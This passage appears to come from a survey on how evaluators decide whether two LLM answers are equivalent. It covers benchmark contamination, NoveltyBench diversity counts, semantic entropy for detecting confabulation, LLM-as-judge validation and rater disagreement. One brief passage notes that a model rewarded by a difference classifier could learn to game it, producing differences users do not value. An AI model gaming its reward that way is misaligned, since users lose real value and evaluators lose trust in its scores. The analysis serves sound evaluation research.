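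Leaks can inflate scores considerably. On APPS, a set of programming problems, the 7-billion-parameter StarCoder model succeeded 4.9 times as often on leaked items as on the others. Some of that gap could arise because popular problems are more likely to appear in public code and may also be easier. Schelpe cites a 2024 study by Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye in which near-copies also contributed to memorisation, at up to 0.8 times the rate of exact copies. A near-copy may share much more of the original's wording than a full rephrasing does.

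Equivalence may also be too narrow a test for this purpose, because the concern is whether having seen the training text makes the test question easier. A worked solution to the same problem with different numbers could help a lot, even though an annotator might reasonably label the pair "related but not duplicates". People would probably agree less about how much help is too much than they did about what counts as a copy.

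### Whether a second answer would benefit the user

*NoveltyBench* measures how many different answers a model gives to requests that allow many, such as "Tell me a riddle". Zhang and colleagues count two answers as different if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other. Otherwise they count the answers as functionally equivalent, as with two stories that have the same plot but different character names.

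This definition fits the purpose view, because it depends on what the user gains from the answers. But it doesn't guarantee an equivalence relation. Someone who has seen "1998" may benefit from "1 October 1998", while someone who has seen the full date gains nothing from the year, so whether the two answers count as distinct can depend on which comes first. Transitivity can fail too. If someone changes a story slightly ten times, each version may add little to the one before it, yet the last could be well worth reading after the first.

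The team labelled 1,100 pairs of answers and trained a small language model on 1,000 of them to recognise functional equivalence. The model classified 79% of the other 100 pairs correctly according to the paper's main text, but 71% according to its appendix.

Even at the higher figure, the classifier's errors could distort the counts a great deal. If it is wrong on a random fifth of all comparisons, and the program groups ten answers as *NoveltyBench* does, ten equivalent answers would produce an average count of about 2.0, and ten different answers about 5.5. Real errors can't be entirely random in this way, because Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an average count of only 1.76, lower than even ten equivalent answers would produce. Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model, had 6.74. A difference that large probably reflects a real difference in variety, but the counts themselves are less reliable.

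The decision on a disputed pair of answers can also change the benchmark's other score, which combines variety with quality. This score assumes that after each answer the user has an 80% chance of asking for another, and an answer equivalent to an earlier one adds nothing to the score. If a model gives two answers that are each rated 10 out of 10, the score is 10 if they count as different but 5.6 if the second counts as a repeat.

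*MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) kept functional equivalence but replaced the classifier with a language model that sorts all ten answers at once. This always produces a partition, but only because the model must assign every answer to a group. Two people independently sorted 100 sets of answers, and their average adjusted Rand index was 0.843. This index compares how two partitions treat each pair of answers, with 1 for identical partitions and 0 for chance agreement. The language model scored 0.762 against one person and 0.791 against the other, so it agreed with them only moderately less than they agreed with each other.

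The study tests whether chatbots become repetitive when they remember a user's earlier conversations. Across six models and five memory systems, memory reduced the number of different answers by 25% on average. The same judge grouped the answers that chatbots gave with and without memory, so any general tendency to merge or split answers should partly cancel out.

Individual counts are easier to dispute. In one case, a user who had earlier praised the guitarist Pat Metheny asked for a musician to represent a country at a diplomatic event. With one memory system, all ten replies named Metheny, but some had him representing the United States and others France. The judge grouped the replies by musician and counted one answer. Someone organising the event would count at least two, because they would also need to know the country.

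Similar judgments are already used to train models. Jain and colleagues describe DARLING, a method that gives a response a higher reward the more it differs from the model's other responses to the same request. It measures difference with a classifier trained on labels from *NoveltyBench*. A model trained this way could learn to produce whatever differences the classifier detects, whether or not users value them.

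### A general and a task-specific definition

Jain and colleagues wrote a separate definition of a meaningful difference for each of eight kinds of request, because they think no single definition can suit every request. For example, two solutions to a mathematics problem should give the same result but may use different methods, while two poems should differ in something like theme or tone.

They tested the definitions with 22 professional annotators, who judged 105 pairs of GPT-4o responses as "same" or "different". Half of the annotators received a general definition, under which responses differ if a user would likely find them meaningfully different for that request. The other half received the definition for that type of request. They left mathematics out of the analysis because several annotators couldn't follow the solutions.

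The specific definitions hardly raised overall agreement, with an alpha of 0.671 compared with 0.660 for the general definition. In the table, each kind of request has 15 pairs and 165 verdicts per group. The last two columns follow from the published agreement rates.

| Kind of request | Alpha, general definition | Alpha, specific definition | Verdicts against the majority, general | Verdicts against the majority, specific |
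|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 0.83 | 1.00 | 2 | 0 |
| Several correct answers | 0.95 | 0.90 | 2 | 4 |
| Random choice | 0.43 | 0.74 | 21 | 6 |
| Practical problem | 0.58 | 0.57 | 14 | 16 |
| Information about the world | 0.49 | 0.41 | 24 | 28 |
| Creative writing | 0.26 | 0.33 | 43 | 34 |
| Advice or opinion | 0.70 | 0.49 | 13 | 23 |
| All | 0.66 | 0.67 | 119 | 111 |

The clearest improvement was for random choices. If someone asks for a number between 1 and 100, a rater using the general definition could reasonably think that 42 and 87 serve equally well. Under the specific definition, different numbers count as different answers.

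The specific definition for advice, which counts two responses as different if they express different viewpoints, may have made the task harder. A cooking class and a star map are different birthday presents, but it isn't obvious that they express different viewpoints. The definition for creative writing lists elements such as tone, genre and theme without specifying how many must change, and agreement on creative writing remained the lowest of all.

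These differences are based on few pairs, and alpha is very sensitive to a few dissenting verdicts when almost all the others are the same. For questions with one correct answer, two dissenting verdicts out of 165 lowered alpha from 1.00 to 0.83.

The design also limited how much the specific definitions could help. Both groups saw a labelled example of each kind of request before starting, so the group with the general definition had learned something about the specific standards. The two groups' majority verdicts had a correlation of 0.90. Jain and colleagues take this as a sign that their definitions match what people naturally consider different. That is plausible, but the shared examples could have produced some of the similarity.

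The definitions do seem to help automated judges. The verdicts of language models given the definitions correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 with the majority verdicts of the people who had only the general definition. The *NoveltyBench* classifier's correlation was 0.60, and only 0.13 on requests with several correct answers, such as "Name a Harry Potter book".

These annotators, like the raters of news interviews, had a definition but no stated purpose, so the experiment only weakly tests the purpose view. Someone choosing a present and someone studying the range of a model's opinions could still need different judgments about whether the cooking class and the star map count as the same answer.

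## Estimating a model's uncertainty from the meanings of its answers

Counting distinct answers gives the same weight to a meaning the model produced once as to one it produced nine times. Semantic entropy takes these frequencies into account, so it can distinguish a model that nearly always answers "Paris" from one that is equally likely to answer "Paris", "Rome" or "London". But a person or program must first sort the answers by meaning, and the decision about a single disputed pair can change the result a great deal.

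### From sampled answers to an entropy

The method of Kuhn and colleagues has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with random sampling on so that its answers can vary.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, given the question.
3. Work out the probability of each group, and compute the entropy of these probabilities.

The formula for the last step is:

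semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability that the model gives an answer in group c, and the sum is over all the groups. The natural logarithm gives the entropy in nats. The entropy is 0 if every answer falls in one group. If k groups are equally likely, it is ln k, the highest value possible for k groups.

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Counting these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94 nats. Grouping the first two by meaning gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33.

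A program can calculate each group's probability from the probabilities the model assigns to the words it generates. If the developer doesn't reveal those, the program can use the share of sampled answers in each group instead. Farquhar and colleagues introduced this version to test GPT-4, and on other models it performed about as well as the first.

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether semantic entropy predicts mistakes, using 30 combinations of models and question sets and sampling ten answers per question. They scored each measure of uncertainty by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.790 on average, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning and 0.698 for a method that asks the model whether its answer is true.

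Semantic entropy detects only wrong answers that vary from sample to sample, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. For instance, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. If a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it every time, its answers have a semantic entropy of 0.

Using semantic entropy in this way also assumes that how often a model gives an answer matches its confidence that the answer is correct. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) state this assumption explicitly in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* and test a consequence of it with two-step questions. Answering the whole question correctly requires getting the second step right, so a model that has the correct answer to the first step should be at least as confident about the second step as about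 the whole question. On 31% of the questions, the share of samples that agreed was higher for the whole question than for the second step alone. Either the model's confidence was inconsistent or the samples were a poor measure of it.

### One year and two full dates

In the BSkyB example, the model gave "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. If the program keeps the year apart from the full date, the groups have probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3:

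−(1/3 × ln 1/3 + 2/3 × ln 2/3) = 0.64

This is close to 0.69, the maximum for two groups. Farquhar and colleagues list the question as one that semantic entropy wrongly flagged as a likely confabulation. The entropy that ignores meaning did not flag it. If the program merges the three answers, the semantic entropy is 0.

Suppose that half of a panel of raters would merge the answers and half would keep them apart. One option is to compute the entropy for each rater's grouping and take the average:

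0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.32

Another option is to skip the groups and work with degrees of similarity. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, describe several measures of this kind. One starts from a table of similarities between all the sampled answers. If "1998" and the full date have a similarity of 0.5, the table is:

| | "1998" | "1 October 1998" | "1 October 1998" |
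|---|---|---|---|
| "1998" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "1 October 1998" | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| "1 October 1998" | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The program divides this matrix by the number of answers and finds its eigenvalues, which describe how the answers spread over independent directions of meaning. The eigenvalues add up to 1, so they can replace the group probabilities in the entropy formula. Here they are 0.79, 0.21 and 0, and the entropy is 0.52. If the similarity were 0, the eigenvalues would be 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the entropy would be 0.64 again. If the similarity were 1, the entropy would be 0. The graded measure therefore agrees with ordinary semantic entropy when the similarity is 0 or 1 and differs only for values in between.

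Both 0.32 and 0.52 can come from the same evenly divided panel. The first figure averages the raters' entropies. The second averages their verdicts and then computes a single entropy. The 0.5s in the table appear where half the raters put a 1 and the others put a 0. This kind of entropy is concave, so the entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the entropies. The gap of 0.20 between the two figures comes entirely from the raters' disagreement. If 90% of raters merged the answers, the two figures would still differ, at 0.06 and 0.18.

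An evaluator who repeatedly picked a rater at random and used that person's groups would get 0.32 on average, though no single rater's groups give this value. The graded figure measures how spread out the answers are if a year and a full date count as half alike. It would be the same whether the 0.5 came from raters disagreeing or from every rater thinking the two answers were partly alike.

Neither figure shows whether the model was unsure of the launch date. A model that can reliably produce the full date may still sometimes give only the year, so its answers can differ in detail without disagreeing about the launch. Asking the model several times for the exact date would help settle this. If it always gave 1 October, the original answers probably differed only in detail, but if it gave several dates, merging the answers hid real uncertainty.

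A third treatment uses the direction of the entailment. In *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question asking whose coronation a William Walton march was written for. Two of the sampled answers are "queen elizabeth" and "queen elizabeth ii", and the second entails the first, just as the full BSkyB date entails the year. Their method treats the vaguer answer as partial ignorance. It assigns the answer's probability to a set of more exact possibilities, then divides it equally among them.

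For BSkyB, the possibilities are 1 October 1998 and some other day in 1998. The full date starts with a probability of 2/3 and receives half of the year's 1/3, which brings it to 5/6. The other days get 1/6, and the entropy is 0.45. (This calculation uses the sample shares as probabilities and leaves out the method's allowance for answers that did not appear in the sample.)

| Treatment of the three BSkyB answers | Entropy in nats |
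|---|---|
| Two separate groups | 0.64 |
| Year and full date half alike | 0.52 |
| Year as a vaguer version of the full date | 0.45 |
| Average over evenly divided raters | 0.32 |
| One group | 0 |

A system that declines to answer when the entropy exceeds 0.5 would not answer under the first two treatments but would under the others. In practice, though, each measure would need its own threshold.

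Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues report that their method outperformed seven others in 40 experiments on short answers. But dividing the probability equally is only a convention. If the model had also answered "12 November 1998", the method would have divided the year's probability among three possibilities instead of two. And since the model twice gave 1 October, it seems unlikely that its answer "1998" refers to some other day.

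Matching rules that ignore missing detail can make the entropy depend on the order of the samples. Chejarla (2026) notes this problem in *Anchor and Check* for a rule that matches an answer giving only a year to every date in that year.

### Checking the groups

Kuhn and colleagues hand-labeled pairs of answers, whereas McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared whole groupings. They had GPT-4-turbo generate questions with several correct answers each, such as a request to name a programming language designed by Microsoft. A person removed unsuitable and duplicate questions, leaving 131, and the researchers collected 100 answers to each from GPT-4o-mini. One person grouped the answers by meaning. Programs then grouped the same answers, and the researchers counted how often the person and each program agreed on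 whether two answers belonged together.

| Program | Agreement where the person found several meanings | Agreement where the person found one meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, given the question | 84% | 80% |
| NLI model, without the question | 85% | 89% |

These figures are lower than the 92.7% and 95.5% that Kuhn and colleagues found, but the programs may not have made more mistakes. Only one person sorted the answers, so the study can't separate a program's errors from groupings that a second person would also have chosen.

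An error rate that looks small can still affect the entropy. Suppose 100 answers all mean the same thing, and a program wrongly puts six of them in a separate group. The program classifies about 89% of the pairs correctly, but the entropy is 0.23 when it should be 0.

McCabe and colleagues also found an error in the opposite direction. A small sample misses rare meanings, so the entropy calculated from ten answers is usually too low. They borrow a remedy from ecologists, who estimate how many species a survey has missed from the number it saw only once:

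estimated number of meanings = groups found × answers / (answers − groups with a single answer)

The correction can magnify a disagreement over grouping. If the year and the full date are separate groups, the estimate for BSkyB is 2 × 3 / (3 − 1) = 3, which implies a third meaning that the model has not yet given. If they are one group, the estimate is 1. McCabe and colleagues took the groups as fixed when they tested their corrections, and they note that wrongly splitting answers can make the final entropy too high.

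Hoche and colleagues argue that the main weakness of these methods is how they compare answers, and that researchers have spent too much effort on the calculations that follow. They tested existing ways of comparing answers on sets of 1,000 pairs. An NLI model gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers with very different lengths, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming Paris as the capital. A general-purpose text encoder gave an average of 0.91 to pairs that differed in the key fact, because the rest of the wording was the same.

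Their replacement is an encoder that they trained on a model's answers to thousands of questions. Another language model marked each answer right or wrong. Training pulled two correct answers to the same question together and pushed a correct and an incorrect one apart. The new encoder improved the AUROC in 120 of 126 comparisons across six small models and six sets of questions, some of them about images. The AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.610 to 0.726 on average. On one set, it rose from 0.488, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.719. The best average AUROC of any measure rose from 0.68 to 0.76.

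This is strong evidence that better comparisons make the measures more useful, but only indirect evidence that the new groups match what people would choose, since nobody sorted the answers by hand. The training also assumes that all correct answers to a question share one meaning, so which answers the encoder learns to treat as equivalent depends on which ones the grading model marked correct. For example, training would teach the encoder to group "1998" with "1 October 1998" if the grading model accepted both, but to separate them if that model had a full date as its reference and rejected the bare year.

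Wrong answers pose a further problem because training never used two incorrect answers as a matching pair. In one reassuring example from Hoche and colleagues, two sentences naming Madrid as the capital of France received a similarity of 0.98, almost the same as two sentences naming Paris. Including the question in the input improved results in all 18 combinations of model and question set, but only modestly on average, from 0.742 to 0.759.

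### When the judge's error rates are known

Correcting for a faulty judge by measuring its errors, as developers do with verifiers in training, has limits. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*. Their judge compares every pair of sampled answers, and its chance of wrongly declaring two answers equivalent depends on their meanings. For example, it might confuse 1998 with 1999 more often than with 1950. Even if the researcher knows every error rate exactly, estimating the entropy takes more data than it would with a judge whose error rates were the same for all pairs.

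The proof concerns three possible meanings and very noisy verdicts. The judge declares two answers with meanings a and b equivalent with this probability:

q + Δ × M(a, b)

The number q is a base rate, M describes how the verdicts depend on the meanings, and Δ is the strength of that dependence. The proof covers the case where Δ is too small, relative to the number of answers n, for anyone to reliably work out each answer's meaning from the verdicts. The overall entropy may still be recoverable from patterns in many verdicts. The table shows how fast the best possible method's squared error shrinks in the worst case, ignoring constant factors. The last column applies these rates to an increase from 1,000 to 1,000,000 answers, with Δ = n^(−0.6).

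| What the researcher has | Squared error shrinks like | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| The true meaning of every answer | 1/n | 1,000-fold |
| Verdicts with the same error rates for all meanings | (n³Δ⁴)^(−1/2) | 7.9-fold |
| Verdicts with error rates that depend on the pair | (n⁴Δ⁶)^(−1/3) | 2.5-fold |
| Verdicts that miss some meanings' true matches more often, with one false-match rate | (n⁵Δ⁸)^(−1/5) | 1.3-fold |

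Pair-dependent errors slow estimation, but it is even slower when the judge recognises true matches better for some meanings than for others and makes false matches at a constant rate.

The difficulty arises near a particular mix of meanings. At that mix, an answer receives the same number of "equivalent" verdicts on average whatever it means, so counting verdicts reveals very little about small changes in the mix, even though those changes alter the entropy. Liu and colleagues' method has to use patterns among four or five answers at a time, which are noisier. For some judges, two mixes with different entropies produce the same averages for every pattern used on up to four answers. If Δ shrinks fast enough, no method can then reliably tell the two mixes apart, however many answers the researcher collects.

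An ordinary semantic entropy score uses about ten answers and a much more accurate program than this one, so the rates here don't predict its error. The model also assumes that verdicts on different pairs are independent once the meanings are fixed, but a real program would probably make the same mistake each time it compared "1998" with "1 October 1998". In ordinary use too, knowing a judge's error rates does not make its verdicts as informative as the true meanings.

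The proof also assumes that each answer has one true meaning. If careful readers disagree about whether two answers mean the same thing, as they might with the BSkyB answers, there is no agreed entropy for the method to estimate or error rate for the researcher to know.

### Marking the answers that test the measure

Equivalence enters a second time when researchers test a measure of uncertainty. To calculate an AUROC, they have to mark the model's answers right or wrong, usually by comparing them with a reference. In the BSkyB example, the model's main answer was "1 October 1998" and the reference gave only the year. The apparent success of semantic entropy depends on both decisions:

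| | Grader accepts the full date | Grader rejects the full date |
|---|---|---|
| Program separates year and date (entropy 0.64) | False alarm | Error correctly flagged |
| Program merges them (entropy 0) | Correct answer, correctly trusted | Missed error |

A program looks good when the grader is similarly strict or lenient. A high AUROC can therefore be partly due to the program and the grader sharing a standard, whether or not that standard suits the people who will use the model.

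*A Tale of Two Error Categories* surveys 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text, published between 2020 and 2026. In 61 of them, a program marked the answers, most often a language model. Only 14 of those 61 (23%) compared the program's marks with human ones.

One study that did check is *Calibrated?* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026), which examines whether mentioning a patient's sexual orientation or religion affects a model's medical answers and its confidence in them. GPT-5-mini marked the answers to the open-ended questions, and its marks agreed with an intensive care clinician's 89% of the time (kappa 0.78). GPT-5-mini also sorted the sampled answers by meaning, so any unusual standard it applied could affect both steps. Testoni and Calixto reviewed the sorting by hand.

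*A Tale of Two Error Categories* tests how much bad marking matters by comparing seven measures of uncertainty on answers from four models. A person marked the answers to 300 questions from two benchmarks, TriviaQA and AmbigQA, and the researchers ranked the measures by AUROC. They then repeated the ranking with marks from many automated judges. They called a judge good if its F1 score against the human marks was above 0.7 and bad if it was below 0.3. The table shows results for the measure that ranked first under human marking in four of the 12 settings.

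| Questions and model | Best measure under human marking | Average rank with good judges | With medium judges | With bad judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 8B | Confidence stated by the model | 2.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen 7B | Share of samples that don't contradict the answer | 1.5 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| AmbigQA, ambiguous, Llama 8B | Probability the model gives to "true" when asked about its answer | 1.4 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
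| AmbigQA, unambiguous, Llama 3B | Probability of the answer, adjusted for length | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The best measure had an average rank between 1.0 and 2.3 in all 12 settings when the judges were good, but its average rank fell to fourth or lower in nine of those settings when the judges were bad. Semantic entropy never ranked first or last under human marking.

Marking errors hurt good measures most even when they are random. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, and a judge accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones. Of the answers it accepts, 96% are correct, and of those it rejects, 24% are. If its errors have nothing to do with the uncertainty scores, the measured AUROC is:

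0.5 + (0.96 − 0.24) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

A measure with a true AUROC of 0.90 then appears to score 0.79, and one with 0.60 appears to score 0.57. The first loses far more but stays ahead. Random errors would reverse the order only if the answers the judge rejected were correct more often than those it accepted. With any better judge, a reversal requires either errors related to the measures' scores or chance variation in a small sample. The paper, drawing on earlier work, gives answer length as one possible link between errors and scores. If a judge tends to reject long answers and a measure tends to rate them as uncertain, the measure gets credit for predicting the judge's mistakes.

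Human marks are a better standard, but contested answers affect them too. The two raters agreed less on ambiguous questions than on ordinary trivia, and they both marked the answers of only one model. In the other settings, the ranking treated as correct depends on one person's verdicts. Marks from a lenient rater and a strict one might have put different measures first.

### Different answers that are all adequate

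Semantic entropy is not a reliable warning of error when a question has several good answers, even if the answers are grouped perfectly by meaning. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, use the question "What is a date?", which could be about a fruit, a day in the calendar or a romantic meeting. A model that gives all three definitions has a high semantic entropy, but every answer is adequate. Another model might repeat one nonsensical definition and have a low entropy. One of McCabe and colleagues' questions asks for a piece by Beethoven. A model that names a different piece in each of ten answers has an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, even if all ten are correct.

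Ilia and Aziz propose judging the adequacy of each sampled answer separately. Their measure of confidence, ProbAR (probability of adequate responses), is the share of answers judged adequate, so it doesn't require deciding whether two answers mean the same thing.

They compared the two approaches on 50 ambiguous questions about short passages, using four sizes of Meta's OPT model. People grouped the sampled answers by meaning, marked each one as adequate or not, and decided whether the model's main answer was correct. ProbAR predicted correctness better than semantic entropy at every model size, even though semantic entropy used the human-made groups. An automated version of ProbAR, in which a language model judged adequacy, also beat semantic entropy with human-made groups.

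This result limits the claim by Hoche and colleagues that comparing answers is the main weakness. Better comparisons should help a great deal on questions with one correct meaning, but on ambiguous questions, varied answers are not a reliable sign of error even when they are compared correctly. The experiment was small, and the OPT models were weak even by 2024 standards. In larger automated tests, ProbAR again did better than semantic entropy in most cases, including on unambiguous questions, where it could detect that a model was consistently wrong.

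ProbAR needs a judge that can recognise an adequate answer without a reference answer. That is feasible when a passage contains the answer. For general-knowledge questions, Ilia and Aziz relied on what the judge model had learned in training, and they didn't check its verdicts on those questions against human ones. A judge that makes the same factual error as the tested model would accept the same wrong answer every time.

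Raters can also still disagree about the same answers, because they now have to decide whether the year is enough instead of whether it means the same as the full date. If "1998" is good enough for the person asking about BSkyB, all three sampled answers are adequate and ProbAR is 1. If the person needs the exact day, only two are adequate and ProbAR is 2/3.

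## Whether keeping the disagreement gives better evaluations, and what it costs

Most forms for comparing answers require exactly one verdict. A rater who thinks that "1998" and "1 October 1998" could reasonably count as either the same or different must still pick one. This forced choice can make raters who hold the same view appear to disagree. The alternative is to ask for a response set, meaning every verdict the rater finds reasonable.

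Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, tested how much this matters when developers choose a language model to replace human raters as a judge. Developers usually pick the model that agrees most often with gold labels based on majority votes. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges picked with standard forced-choice tests performed up to 31% worse than those picked using response sets. Most of the tasks concerned properties such as toxicity, relevance and fluency. Three concerned entailment, but none asked whether two answers are equivalent, so applying the result to answer matching is an inference.

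### How a forced choice hides agreement

Suppose a group of people and two judge models consider the same pair of answers. (A model can have percentages like these because its verdict may vary when a program asks it many times.)

| | Accepts only "same" | Accepts only "different" | Accepts both | Chooses "same" when forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Judge A | 30% | 30% | 40% | 60% |
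| Judge B | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% |

The people who accept both verdicts choose "same" a quarter of the time, so the total share of "same" votes is 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.40, and the gold label is "different". Judge A has the same response sets but chooses "same" three quarters of the time when it accepts both verdicts, so it usually answers "same" (0.30 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.60). Judge B never accepts both verdicts, but its votes match the people's exactly.

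Suppose a developer wants to give credit whenever at least half of people would find "same" reasonable. Here 70% of people do, so the answer deserves credit. Judge A also reaches 70% and gives credit. Judge B reaches only 40% and wrongly withholds it, yet the forced-choice test ranks judge B higher.

Guerdan and colleagues separate three influences on a vote. Each rater has a stable response set, the verdicts that person would consistently endorse when working carefully, and differences between these sets are real differences in how people read the item. Lapses of attention can make the set a rater reports differ from the stable one. Finally, a forced choice makes the rater pick one verdict from the set. For each item, the model is:

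forced-choice votes = F × E × stable response sets

E is a table of error rates, giving the chance that a rater with one stable set reports a different one. F gives the chance that a rater picks each verdict from a reported set. In the example, nobody makes errors, and the people and judge A differ only in F.

Even without errors, we can't infer the response sets from the votes alone. A 40% vote for "same" could come from the people in the table, or from a group in which 20% accept only "same" and 80% accept both answers but choose "same" a quarter of the time. Everyone in the second group finds "same" reasonable, although most voted against it.

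The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both verdicts are reasonable. The people and judge A would then both report 30% "same", 40% "maybe" and 30% "different". For pairs of answers, "depends on how exact the answer must be" would probably work better than "maybe", which raters may also choose when they can't decide. A response set has the same weakness, since someone who doesn't know whether a chemical name and a formula match might tick both boxes.

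The right wording depends on why both verdicts are reasonable. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes ambiguous tasks, which lack the information needed to settle on one interpretation, from vague ones, which don't make clear where to draw the line. The "when" in the BSkyB question is ambiguous, and adding "on what date" would settle it. Whether 8,333 is close enough to 8,282 is a vague question and needs a cutoff.

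### How strong the evidence for response sets is

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an earlier version of the 2025 paper, describes the experiments in detail. The researchers prompted each model ten times per item for a forced choice and for a response set. They then tested the judges on two practical tasks. In the first, a judge's ratings determined which outputs to allow or block, and the researchers counted how often people's ratings led to the same decision. In the second, the judge's ratings provided an estimate of the share of outputs with a given property.

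The choice of judge could matter a great deal. On a task about the fluency of summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on one measure of how closely a model's votes resembled people's, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of the share of summaries that were fluent. Using GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 0.28 to the error of that estimate, which runs from 0 to 1. On SNLI, however, the judge that ranked first by kappa also ranked first on the practical test.

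A large gap in these results is that the researchers had real response sets from the models but none from people, because the existing human data contained only forced choices. They therefore simulated the human sets, varying the chance that someone who had picked the negative verdict also found the positive one reasonable. They took the range of plausible values from the models, and it was wide (0.1 to 0.53 on the fluency task, for example). Forced choices lose little if few people privately accept a second verdict. When the simulated chance was below about 0.2 to 0.3, the best way of comparing forced-choice distributions did nearly as well as response sets, although comparing majority labels was already worse.

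The simulation also leaves out the overlap between "entailment" and "neutral", which matters most for comparing answers. For the SNLI and MNLI items, it assumed that some people who had chosen "contradiction" would also accept "entailment", but that no one who had chosen "neutral" would accept another label. When raters disagree about whether one answer entails another, they are often deciding between "entailment" and "neutral", as with Sir James's nod. A direct test would ask people to judge pairs of answers both by choosing one label and by marking every label they accept.

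Such a test needn't be large. To repair old forced-choice data, Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting both a forced choice and a response set on a small subset, then using the relation between them to estimate response sets for the rest. This worked almost as well as complete response sets, with 100 paired ratings according to the paper's main text and 200 according to its appendix. The estimate assumes that the relation is the same for every item, which was true by design in the simulation. It may fail if raters resolve doubts about dates differently from doubts about names.

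### How many raters an evaluation needs

The number of raters depends on whether an evaluation reports on single answers or on a whole benchmark. Sampling error is easy to calculate. If *p* is the share of a population that gives each verdict, the expected squared error of the shares found by asking *m* random people is:

(1 − Σp²) / m

The variance is inversely proportional to the number of raters, so halving the standard error takes four times as many raters. Suppose a model gives 100 contested answers on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, and half the population would accept each of those answers. The table shows the standard errors for this case in percentage points.

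| Raters per contested answer | Share accepting a single answer | Model's score, new raters for each answer | Model's score, same raters throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 22 | 0.22 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 16 | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 11 | 0.11 | 1.1 |

The last column assumes the worst case, in which each person is either lenient about all 100 answers or strict about all 100. In that case, having the same five people judge every answer leaves ten times as much error in the score as having five new people judge each one. An evaluator who wants only an average score should therefore spread the work over many raters and can ask very few of them about each answer. Asking twenty raters about each answer makes sense when someone will use the verdicts on individual answers.

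Clearer forms can also save money by reducing the number of ratings needed. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item on a form with a "both" option was as good for selecting judges as three ratings per item on a form without one. But response sets may slow raters down, which would make each rating cost more.

An evaluator can also collect verdicts in two stages, sending a pair to more raters only if the first few disagree. Suppose 80 of 1,000 pairs divide people evenly, and 98% of people agree on each of the other 920. Five raters per pair would disagree on about 75 of the contested pairs and 88 of the clear ones. Sending those 163 pairs to 15 more people would bring the total to about 7,450 verdicts, compared with 20,000 for 20 raters on every pair. The evaluator should estimate the share of people giving each verdict from the 15 later verdicts alone, because the pairs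 were selected for disagreement among the first five.

Free-form answers require extra rating work that ordinary labelling doesn't. In ChaosNLI, researchers can reuse the 100 verdicts on an item for every model they test. But a verdict on whether two free-form answers mean the same thing applies only to that pair, and a new model may word its answers in ways nobody has rated. Some answers, such as "1998", will recur, but for the rest the evaluator needs new human ratings or a program that predicts how raters would disagree.

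### Whether models can stand in for people

A panel of models is far cheaper than a panel of people, but adding models soon stops helping. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* measures this by having 32 models label the ChaosNLI items and comparing their vote shares with those of the human raters. It then calculates how many randomly drawn human verdicts would have the same average squared error.

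| Items | Human verdicts that 32 models are worth | Estimated limit with more models |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| SNLI | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 3.4 | 3.7 |

The limit exists because the models share many of their errors. Averaging removes errors specific to individual models but not shared ones, so the panel's error levels off, while the error of a human sample keeps falling as it grows. The estimated limits assume that any additional models would resemble the existing 32.

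Choosing models that make different mistakes helps somewhat. The study tested this in panels of five or seven by replacing up to two of the most accurate models with less accurate ones that duplicated the others less. The new panels were slightly more accurate and came closer to the human distribution in all eight cases. But a panel's errors can become more varied while its vote shares move farther from people's.

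A panel equivalent to two to four human verdicts could replace a very small group of raters, but not the 20 needed for a reasonable estimate on a single contested pair. The figures come from entailment items, most of which were selected because earlier raters had disagreed on them, so a panel might be equivalent to more or fewer human verdicts in answer matching.

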